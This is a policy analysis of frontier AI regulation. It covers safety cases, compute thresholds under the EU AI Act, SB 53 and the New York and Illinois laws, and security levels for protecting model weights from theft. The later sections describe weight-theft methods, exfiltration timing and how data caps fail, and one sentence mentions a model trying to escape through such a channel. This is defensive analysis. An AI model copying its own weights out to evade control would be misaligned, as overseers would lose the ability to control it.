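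*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises developers' safety cases for AI because they concentrate on tests at the time of release, whereas an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions throughout its development. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since adopted the idea. Feakins, Habli and Morgan want developers to record and justify earlier choices too, such as changing the training to limit what a model learns about weapons. This would improve the safety case, and it matches Guide 51's preference for safe design, but it wouldn't produce a failure rate.

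A rough estimate may still be better than none. Some researchers break a possible attack into steps and estimate each step with and without help from AI. Suppose 200 criminal groups attack small firms with ransomware each year, 5 per cent succeed, and each success costs €1 million. The expected loss is €10 million. If AI draws in another 100 groups and doubles the success rate, the expected loss rises to €30 million. The inputs are guesses, but an outsider can see them and dispute them, including the assumption that the success rate doubles.

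The main objection is false precision, because a single figure hides its uncertainty and leads readers to make comparisons it cannot support. This objection is serious for loss of control, where a number would mostly reflect the opinion of whoever supplied it. It is weaker for cybercrime, where there are at least records of attacks from before AI.

### Problems that remain open

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* lists questions at each stage of the process without proposing answers. The hardest question for anyone setting a limit may be which baseline to use. Many developers judge a model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to a baseline, which could be what people can do without AI, the developer's previous model, or a competitor's model. In the ransomware example, the marginal risk is €20 million if the baseline is a world without AI, and close to zero if the baseline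 is a similar model that a rival already sells.

A moving baseline can also hide a steady increase in expected harm. If a developer accepts a 10 per cent increase over the previous model, and each new model adds that much, the expected harm after ten models is 2.6 times the original level, although every release passed the test. Ziosi and colleagues warn that the industry could drift in this way without anybody noticing. European transport regulators also compare new systems with existing ones, but they require a new system to be at least as safe.

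The standards require a company to consider how well its safeguards work and how they might fail. This is harder for AI safeguards than for pressure valves, which engineers have long experience with, because many AI safeguards are only a few years old and some have no sustained record in real use.

The paper also sorts the problems by cause, which helps in deciding what a new standard could achieve. Some problems remain because researchers have not agreed on an answer, such as how much access outside testers need. A standards committee that ruled on such a question now would mostly be guessing. Others arise because established risk management does not fit frontier AI, and the paper puts the link between acceptance criteria and actual harm in this group. Still others arise because organisations do not fully follow existing guidance. For example, existing documents already tell organisations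 to consider foreseeable misuse, but most organisations do not do so systematically. A regulator could act on that without waiting for another standard.

### How law joins the two

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, made the previously voluntary frameworks mandatory for large developers, which it defines by training computation and revenue. Each must write, publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how the developer sets thresholds for catastrophic risk and how it approaches incorporating national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices.

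The legislature did not name a standard or require developers to conform to one. A developer could map its thresholds to ISO 31000 line by line, or just write a paragraph saying that it took the standard into account, which would be little better than a crosswalk. The law has more force where a developer has made a specific promise, because the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if the developer breaks its own framework. This probably gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep those promises vague.

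The EU has gone further in specifying what a framework should contain. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and the voluntary Code of Practice explains how they can do so until harmonised standards exist. According to the text that METR quotes, signatories must define measurable risk tiers in terms of capabilities, with at least one tier above the model's current level. They also leave a safety margin for weak tests or safeguards that users get around, and express their risk estimates in a form such as a score, a probability distribution, or a table of likelihood against impact. The Code therefore combines the developers' thresholds with the standards' idea of risk. It also provides for outside assessors and monitoring after release, and includes a measure on securing model weights.

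Most of the frameworks that Ziosi and her colleagues examined in 2025 were vague about resources for managing risk or did not mention them. The Code addresses both resources and responsibilities. A company must assign four jobs: owning the risk, supporting and monitoring the people who own it, checking independently that the arrangements work, and overseeing the whole process. It must also give the people who do these jobs enough money, staff, information and computing power. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) draws on practice in other safety-critical industries to interpret these provisions, and includes a checklist.

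Harmonised standards for general-purpose models are still a long way off. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, states that the Commission had not requested any. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for standards on high-risk systems. By October 2026 they had one harmonised standard, EN 18286, and were still working on the others.

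The regulation that postponed the high-risk duties took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before many of them would have begun. Duties for systems used in areas such as hiring now start on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. Those for AI inside regulated products, such as lifts, start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, by the law scholar Raposo (2026), argues that the changes are largely cosmetic and only give Brussels more time. She believes the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, which a delay does not change. The delay does help companies that would otherwise have had to prove compliance without any standards.

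The regulation also obliges the Commission to request, without undue delay, standards that let a manufacturer satisfy both the AI Act and the older product laws. In the Future of Life Institute's copy of the text, this duty covers only the rules for high-risk systems. If the Commission requested standards for general-purpose models today and the committees took the usual three years, the standards would be ready at the end of 2029.

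## Training compute as a legal threshold

California's SB 53 and the strictest part of the EU AI Act apply only to developers of the largest models, and both laws define "largest" mainly by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimals. People often confuse FLOP with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. Even *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, mixes the two up.

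### Estimating training compute

For a language model, a short formula gives a good estimate:

*C* = 6 × *N* × *D*

In the formula *C* ≈ 6*ND*, *C* is the training compute, *N* is the number of parameters (the model's weights), and *D* is the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The model's prediction takes about two (one multiplication and one addition), and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more.

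Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The training compute is 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. This is above the EU's threshold of 10^25, so the model belongs to the EU's most heavily regulated group. It is below the 10^26 threshold in the laws of California, New York and Illinois, so it does not count as a frontier model in California.

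The developer can also estimate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they run, their top speed and the share of that speed they reach in practice. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include both methods. The Commission's figures for an Nvidia H100 chip are a top speed of 989 trillion operations per second, with half of that reached in practice. At that rate, training the example model would take 10,000 chips about 84 days.

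The formula works for models that use all their parameters for every token. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these *N* should be the number used. If the example model used 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, the estimate would drop to 3.6 × 10^24, which is below both thresholds.

### What the thresholds trigger

The American threshold of 10^26 FLOP comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more compute than that. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, but CSIS finds that most state bills still base their threshold on it.

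| Law | Compute line | Revenue test | What it triggers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | None | Reports to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | None | Notification, model evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | $500 million for the fuller duties | Transparency reports, and incident reports within 15 days. Large developers also need a safety framework and must summarise their risk assessments | In force since January 2026 |
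| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Same | Similar duties, but incident reports within 72 hours. Large developers also file a disclosure statement and share the regulator's costs | From January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Same | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits for large developers | From January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |

The revenue test in the three states covers the previous calendar year and includes affiliated companies' revenue. Under the California statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a frontier developer with revenue below $500 million need only publish basic facts such as a model's release date, languages and intended uses, report critical safety incidents, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

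New York's law also originally used compute to define large developers. In 2026 legislators replaced that definition with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Illinois uses the same two numbers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that large developers there must have a safety framework from January 2028, and the bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* includes the yearly audits.

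In the EU, a model counts as a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Training compute above 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that a model belongs in this category. A provider must estimate the model's training compute before the main training run begins. If the estimate is above the threshold, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the figure to two significant digits and explaining its method. Otherwise, it must keep tracking the total.

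A provider can contest the presumption by showing that its model is not among the most advanced, for example with actual or forecast benchmark results. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Promising good safeguards doesn't help, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way to manage a risk that the model still poses. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The provider may ask for a reassessment six months after the designation.

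Both thresholds can change. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend its figure when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but the figure is still 10^25 in *Article 51* (European Commission, official text as of 27 July 2026). *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

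### Who decides how to count

No recognised standards body appears to have published a method for counting training compute under these laws. The state laws count the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes, but they don't explain how to calculate the total. The most detailed instructions are in the Commission's guidelines, which don't bind providers. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so most companies will probably follow them.

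The Frontier Model Forum has also published a brief on measuring training compute, though its members are companies that would have to do the counting. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes seven principles for a future standard, meant to make it harder to game, avoid discouraging safety work, and produce consistent results across companies and countries.

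Under the Commission's general rule, a provider should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes compute used to generate synthetic data (training text that a model produces), even for samples the provider discards, unless the data is public. If a provider builds a model by merging the weights of other models, the compute used to train those models counts too. Compute for safety tests does not count, so more testing can't push a model over the threshold. Compute for failed experiments is also excluded if they contributed only what the engineers learned from them.

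Choices about which computation to count can decide whether a model crosses a legal threshold. Suppose a company trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 7.5 trillion tokens. This takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP, 10 per cent below the EU's threshold. The company then has the model write 2 trillion tokens of practice problems with solutions, and keeps the best tenth. Writing takes about two operations per parameter for each token, because the parameters are not being updated, so it adds 8 × 10^23 FLOP. Fine-tuning the model on the 200 billion tokens kept adds another 2.4 × 10^23. The total is 1.004 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the threshold.

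If the company had published all the practice problems, the compute for writing them would not count, and the total would be 9.24 × 10^24. Reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and the developer's software adjusts it to make successful behaviour more likely, could have a larger effect. Each token of an attempt takes about two operations per parameter to write and six to learn from. A trillion tokens of attempts would add 1.6 × 10^24 operations, enough to put the original model over the threshold without any practice problems.

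A model ten times as large would raise the same issue at California's threshold of 10^26 operations. SB 53 expressly counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but does not mention generating synthetic data. The total would exceed the threshold, at 1.004 × 10^26, if a court treated generating the data as part of training, but would otherwise be 9.24 × 10^25.

The Commission also accepts estimates that a provider believes are accurate to within 30 per cent. A company that reports 8 × 10^24 in good faith may therefore have used as much as 1.04 × 10^25.

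A company that modifies somebody else's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than about a third of the original model's training compute. For the model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, that limit is 1.2 × 10^25. A company could therefore use 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to modify it without becoming its provider, even though that exceeds the threshold for an entire new model. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the limit is a third of 10^25. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications are likely to be this large at present.

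### The case for compute as a first filter

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that regulators should use compute as an "initial filter" to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Tests of those models would then determine what safeguards they need, since exceeding a compute threshold does not prove that a model is dangerous.

Filtering models by training compute relies on the link between compute and performance, which researchers have measured in scaling laws. More capable models can do more harm, at least if people misuse them or lose control of them.

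Compute also has practical advantages as a threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned, notes that developers can estimate compute before they build a model and that there are fairly authoritative ways to measure it. Operators of computing facilities might be able to check the figure. A large training run is also hard to hide because it uses thousands of specialised chips for weeks, and only a few companies make those chips.

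A compute threshold exempts most companies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that the burden on industry is low because only a few companies can do frontier training runs. A university laboratory or small start-up can usually tell from its budget that the rules do not apply.

None of this explains why the threshold should be 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews treaty proposals with suggested thresholds of 10^21, 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousand-fold range. Their proponents disagree about how cautious to be, and nobody has a formula for converting FLOP into expected harm.

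### Where the filter fails

Training compute predicts a model's abilities less well as developers find more efficient training methods. Suppose the compute needed for a particular ability halves every year. An ability that took 10^26 FLOP in 2024 would take 6.25 × 10^24 in 2028, so a model could have it and stay below the EU's threshold. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes "effective compute", which adjusts the raw figure for better methods. Using this measure could help, but a regulator would need to know how good a company's secret methods are, and the number would no longer be easy to calculate or check.

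Meanwhile, companies are using more compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the compute used for frontier systems doubles about every six months. According to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), no known model was above 10^26 in February 2025. CSIS reports that by May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed three models above that level (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26. The true numbers were probably higher, because Epoch relies on estimates and leading developers often don't publish the information it needs to make them.

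*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 training FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10^26. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites other analysts who expect about 30 models above 10^26 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Many of these models will be ordinary for their time.

A fixed compute threshold covers more and more unremarkable models while missing some small, capable ones. Raising it exempts the unremarkable models but also more of the small, capable ones, and lowering it does the opposite. Heim and Koessler suggest revising thresholds as often as every couple of months. Scholefield and colleagues contrast this with a treaty proposal for yearly reviews. If the threshold changed every two months, a company could start an 84-day training run under one threshold and finish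 it under another.

Developers can also improve a model's results after training by running more computation each time somebody uses it. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10^14 FLOP to write an answer of 1,000 tokens. If it first writes 99,000 tokens of reasoning, it needs a hundred times as much, and on a difficult problem it will often do better. The training compute is the same in both cases. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that existing thresholds do not address this computation at all. It describes them as a useful screen at the training stage, but not a way to govern what happens afterwards.

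This gap is serious, though the extra computation costs money at every use. Someone with a small budget therefore can't ask many hard questions this way, but a criminal group or a government with plenty of chips could.

Distillation is a bigger problem because its benefits last. In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher", and the student acquires some of the teacher's ability using a fraction of the compute. (A company can use the same technique to copy a rival's model.) Training a student with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × (3 × 10^10) × 10^13, or 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. This is less than a fifth of the EU's threshold and less than a fiftieth of the American one.

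Under the Commission's guidelines, a student model's training compute includes the compute its teacher uses to write private training data, but not the compute used to train the teacher. Even so, the student may stay below the 10^25 FLOP threshold for systemic risk. If a teacher with 400 billion parameters wrote all 10 trillion tokens, it would use 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and the student's total would be 9.8 × 10^24. That is slightly below the threshold but above 10^23, the Commission's rough line for calling a model general-purpose, so the provider would need documentation and a copyright policy but would have none of the duties on systemic risk.

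The position is less clear when a company distils its own model. The guidelines treat anything a provider develops from its main training run as the same model, and they name distillation as a technique that makes it hard to say where a model ends. On that reading, a student of a regulated model remains regulated. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), from the law firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, similarly concludes that the original model's compute counts when deciding whether a smaller variant is general-purpose. Yet the guidelines also exclude the teacher's training compute "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model", which supports the opposite conclusion.

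An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million in compute, probably in response to R1, a cheap and capable model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Legislators later removed the clause. CSIS points out that it would have missed small, powerful models built without distillation.

### Capability thresholds and company-wide duties

Laws could instead regulate models for what they can do. The AI Act formally does this already, since compute only creates a presumption about capabilities. Executive Order 14409 also uses a capability test, a classified benchmark of cyber skills.

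Nobody can test a model before it exists, and tests of a finished model are often hard to interpret. Scholefield and colleagues note that changing the wording of a prompt can substantially change a score. They also discuss the argument that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes may not be dangerous. Answering biology exam questions is much easier than guiding an amateur through making a weapon. A developer that runs its own tests also has an incentive not to look very hard for dangerous abilities.

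Compute and capability tests have complementary strengths, so it is reasonable to use compute to decide who must test and the test results to decide which safeguards they need. A regulator still needs some way to reach dangerous models below the compute threshold. The EU can do this by designating individual models, but SB 53 includes no similar power. California's legislators dropped a proposal for the attorney general to report on dangers from smaller developers, although they acknowledged in the final law that such developers may pose catastrophic risks in future.

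Another approach is to put duties on the company instead of the model. For example, a law could cover every model from any company that spends over $1 billion a year on AI development. It would include distilled models and those used only internally, and nobody would have to count the FLOP used to train each one. This approach also suits duties that concern the whole organisation, such as protecting whistleblowers or securing its computers.

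The state laws include a revenue test, but it matters only for a company that has trained, or started to train, a model above 10^26 FLOP. The safety framework that the company must write covers only its frontier models. The 30-billion-parameter student model would fall outside the framework even if its developer earned $50 billion a year.

Company size is also a poor guide to danger. A start-up with no revenue could train a frontier model with several billion dollars from investors and escape the fuller duties, while a supermarket group that trained one would have to meet all of them because of its grocery sales. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* concludes that generic thresholds for developers seem "generally undesirable". *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, still lists which companies to cover among the decisions California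 faces.

### Answering the five coverage questions

The legal trigger is fairly clear in both the EU and California, and it comes early. A provider in the EU must notify the Commission once it can foresee that a model will exceed the compute threshold, and California's definition of a frontier developer includes a company that has only started training. However, many of California's disclosure duties begin when the company releases the model.

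The thresholds apply to individual models and are based on the amount of computation used in training. In the three American states, the extent of a developer's obligations depends on the company's size. Any measurement of danger comes later, through the evaluations and risk assessments that the laws require.

Verification is the least satisfactory part of these thresholds. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the EU and American rules rely on companies' own figures, with no independent technical means of verifying them or discovering undeclared training runs. Executive Order 14110 relied on cloud companies being able to notice and report relevant runs, but a developer with its own data centre has no outside cloud company to do so. Electricity use and chip purchases could reveal a large understatement, but they would be of little use for distinguishing a run of 9 × 10^24 operations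 from one of 1.1 × 10^25.

*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself and restrict their access to the market. Just before then, the evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That may be enough to examine a few models closely, but probably not the 165 in the forecast for 2028, let alone to search for capable models below the compute threshold. New York has given the job to an office in its Department of Financial Services, and Illinois to its emergency management and homeland security agency.

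Penalties for breaking the rules differ greatly between the EU and New York. The EU can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. New York's legislators cut the state's maximum penalties to a tenth of what they had first set, so a developer now risks $1 million the first time it breaks the law and $3 million after that. For a company with just over $500 million in annual revenue, the penalty for a first violation is at most 0.2 per cent of that revenue. The amended law in New York State Senate's *S. 8828* applies these penalties only to large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that conceals a critical safety incident would break the law but owe nothing under that clause.

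## Protecting model weights from theft

In both the EU and California, a large developer whose model crosses the compute threshold has security duties as well as testing duties, because anyone who gains access to its systems can copy the weights that all that computation produced. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites estimates that training cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids this cost and needs only the model's architecture (how its layers fit together), which the weights themselves may reveal, and enough computing power to run the model. RAND put the running cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief can also run the model without the developer's filters and monitoring.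 Besides the LLaMA leak of 2023, RAND counts one arguable case, involving a model that performed close to GPT-4. The chief executive of the French company Mistral confirmed that leak in January 2024.

The size of model weights makes them harder to steal, since an engineer can memorize a model's architecture but not a terabyte of numbers.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND's team interviewed about thirty experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to gain access to model weights. Some are ordinary, such as guessing passwords or attacking outdated software. Others involve bribing an employee, picking up the faint signals that computers give off, or armed break-ins. A $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device. Attackers have already used most of the 38 methods against real targets.

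The team then divided attackers into five classes by their money, skills, staff and existing access, and defined a security level (SL) for each. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what it demands |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication, access logs, commercial security products |
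| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Encrypted weights on servers only, outside penetration tests, a team on call |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Access only through software that makes copying hard, background checks, regular attacks by a hired expert team |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies, which can each run over 100 a year | Hardware limits on outgoing data, chips that protect the weights while in use, a security team of about 100 |
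| SL5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network, very few trusted suppliers, supervised access for everyone |

RAND asked the experts to score from 1 to 5 how feasible each attack was for each class of attacker. It then placed each defence in the lowest level whose attackers could realistically use the attack it prevents. Eight attacks scored 1 for every class up to the crime syndicates but higher for states, so a company with good protection against criminals may never have considered them.

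The upper levels also require independent layers of defence, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. SL3 requires two, SL4 four and SL5 eight. The number rises because states stockpile "zero-days" (flaws that a product's maker doesn't yet know about) and can probably use them to get through several layers at once.

All this rests on expert judgement, and the experts agreed much more about the lower security levels than the higher ones. Some thought that the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Under RAND's SL3, up to 100 employees can run their own code on the weights with limited output, and 20 can make copies. Some experts wanted to limit access to the low tens of people, which others called unnecessary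 or unworkable. RAND is more cautious about SL5 than SL4. It says that an SL4 system "can likely thwart" the attackers it is designed for, but that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet build an SL5 system.

### Where the leading developers stand

The best current evidence is a *Financial Times* report of 4 December 2026. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below SL3. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) summarises the same report as putting both below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied the two companies' security, said on the record that neither fully meets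 SL3.

Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems, and Reuters could not verify the report, so there is reason to doubt the exact grade. But in its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic described sophisticated insiders and state attackers with new zero-days as "out of scope" for its current safeguards, and said no frontier developer was secure enough against them. A company has little to gain from understating its security in public, so it is reasonable to assume that neither developer could reliably keep out a capable government.

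AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) relays a *New York Times* report that US officials suspect hackers tied to China of breaching several federal agencies, including sensitive networks that the CIA and FBI use. The hackers apparently had Artex, an AI tool that automates attacks. If the officials are right, government security rules did not keep these hackers out of government networks, so the same rules may not keep such attackers out of AI companies either.

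### What the existing security documents cover

ISO/IEC 27001 is a standard for managing information security. A company lists its information assets, assesses the risks to them, chooses safeguards, or "controls", and checks its choice against the 93 controls in an annex. NIST's catalogue, SP 800-53, contains over a thousand controls, many of them grouped into low, moderate and high baselines. FedRAMP uses these baselines to approve cloud services for US federal agencies. Impact Level 6 is the US military's standard for cloud providers that handle information classified up to Secret. The *SL5 Control Catalog* describes it as four layered sets of requirements, starting with FedRAMP's high baseline and adding rules for national security systems and classified information.

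| Document | Names weights as an asset? | What determines its strictness | Attacker it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 | No | The company's own risk assessment | Whichever the company chooses |
| SP 800-53 | No | How much harm a breach would do | No single class: hostile attacks, human error, foreign intelligence and more |
| FedRAMP High | No | The same, for federal data in the cloud | The same |
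| Impact Level 6 | No | The data's classification | Foreign intelligence services, by implication |

The four documents don't use the word "weights", but they cover weights because they apply to information in general. The last column shows a bigger problem. A developer can hold an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate after deciding that criminals are its main worry, and its certificate looks the same as that of a company preparing for spies.

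RAND uses existing documents only as parts of its security levels. SL3 includes the measures in NIST's SP 800-171, which is for contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified government information. SL4 includes the FedRAMP High controls. SL5 includes protection equivalent to that for top secret "compartmented" intelligence, a stricter category than the Secret data covered by Impact Level 6. In NIST's mapping terms, FedRAMP High is integral to SL4 but not equal to it, since a developer with FedRAMP High approval has met only one of the several dozen items listed for SL4.

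The approval also covers only the cloud service that agencies use. A developer might run one copy of its model in an approved government cloud while its researchers work with another on an ordinary cluster, which a thief would probably target instead. RAND includes targeting less secure extra copies among its 38 attack methods and warns that such copies can undo otherwise comprehensive protection.

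### The SL5 draft

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project founded in March 2025, is trying to turn RAND's top security level into a usable standard. Its contributors include security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft published in March, assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure.

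The draft is an overlay, a selection of controls from SP 800-53 with extra instructions for a particular kind of system. It prints NIST's text for each control, followed by what SL5 adds, so a security team that already uses SP 800-53 can see the difference. The overlay is still partial, and the complete version will build on Impact Level 6. Thiergart and colleagues leave the detailed mapping between the two to later revisions.

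Under the draft, a developer would train and run its most dangerous models on a network with no outside connections. The weights would sit within that network in "Weight Enclaves", each in a single building, where only tested and signed code could run. Researchers could not run commands interactively there, as many now do. The rooms would follow US rules for handling secret intelligence, with shielding against radio signals, double-doored entrances and no wireless devices. Two authorised people would have to be present at all times.

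Some of this doesn't exist yet. The draft calls for AI chips that protect the weights even when an attacker controls the computer around them. Thiergart and colleagues find that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the computer's main processor for part of that protection. Commercial chip makers also don't plan for an attacker who opens up the hardware. Thiergart and colleagues aren't sure that a private company can vet its employees well enough without government help.

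Shielded buildings and new chips take years, so the Task Force's first draft covers only work that companies must start early. The Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. The draft is mainly intended for a company close to automating AI research, and it cites OpenAI's expectation of having automated researchers by 2028. The shielded buildings could easily be finished late. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national programme for hardware, software, personnel and facilities, so that the United States would at least have the option of using SL5.

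### NIST's overlays for AI

NIST is developing its own overlays, which would have more official authority. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS)* names model weights among the components to protect, which addresses the first complaint about the older documents. The project plans overlays for five uses: adapting and using generative AI, using and fine-tuning predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and the work of AI developers.

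Progress is slow. NIST published a concept paper in August 2025 and planned to release a first full draft early in fiscal year 2026, which began that October. In January 2026 it released an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive AI, meaning systems that forecast or classify. By December the project's page listed only one later update, the change of name in October. NIST has not published a draft of the overlay for developers, which matters most for frontier weights.

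The starting point is also low for protecting model weights. In its outline, NIST (2026) assumes that an organisation already has the moderate baseline, which is for systems where a breach would cause serious but not severe or catastrophic harm. NIST has invited other suggestions. RAND puts the high baseline at SL4 and still considers it insufficient against a state's top-priority operations. An overlay can add controls to a baseline, but this one would have to add a great many to make up the difference. NIST also says the overlays are voluntary.

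### How long it takes to copy a model

The control SC-7(10) in SP 800-53 calls for an organisation to prevent "exfiltration", the unauthorised removal of data, and to test its defences as often as it chooses. NIST's notes suggest techniques such as watching for unusual amounts or types of outgoing traffic. They set no limit on how fast data can leave, but an overlay can add one.

The time needed to copy a file is its size in bits divided by the speed of the connection. A trillion weights at one byte each come to 8 × 10^12 bits. At 100 megabits per second, an ordinary office speed, copying them takes 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours. At 1 megabit per second, it takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days. If the security team notices the traffic after a week, a thief using the faster line will have finished six days earlier, while one using the slower line will have less than 8 per cent of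 the model. A company could comply with SC-7(10) using either line.

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues adds the missing limit by requiring hardware that caps the flow of data out of a Weight Enclave, so that the cap holds even if nobody notices the attack. It would also hold if the thief were an employee or if the model itself tried to escape. The draft doesn't give a figure for the cap and lists the right threshold as an open question.

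RAND suggests that at SL4, the total flow through all connections might be limited to 5 per cent of the model's size per year. For a one-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 13 kilobits per second, so a full copy would take 20 years.

A thief may not need a full copy, though. RAND notes that models still perform decently with only four bits per weight, which halves the file. Many models also consist of partly separate "experts", so a quarter of the weights might be enough to be dangerous. Together, these two reductions would shrink the terabyte to 125 gigabytes, which would take less than 12 days to transfer at 1 megabit per second and two and a half years at RAND's limit. RAND therefore recommends assuming that the model is at least ten times smaller than its actual size.

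The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about caps on outgoing data. Some thought them extremely useful and cheap, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate use. How well a cap works depends largely on what the model is for, because the model's answers leave through the same connection. A public chatbot that holds 100 million conversations a day and writes 3,000 bytes in each sends out 300 gigabytes a day. A cap that allows this much traffic would also let an attacker take a terabyte of weights in just over three days. Spreading the service over 50 sites doesn't help if the attacker has broken into all of them and takes a different fiftieth of the weights from each.

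It is much easier to cap the output of a model that only does research inside the company, since its results may amount to a few reports and some code. Thiergart and colleagues say that their cap works only if the model is much larger than the output it has to send, and that otherwise a developer needs other controls.

### What the laws require

Under SB 53, a large developer's safety framework must describe how it secures unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. Unlike the four older documents, the law explicitly mentions weights. "Unreleased" most naturally means weights that the developer hasn't published, even if customers can use the model online. But the law doesn't set a security level, so a developer could comply by accurately describing SL2 measures.

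California's reporting rule is weaker still, because theft of the weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. Until such harm occurs, a developer has no duty to report the theft under that heading, even if it discovers that a foreign agency has copied its best model.

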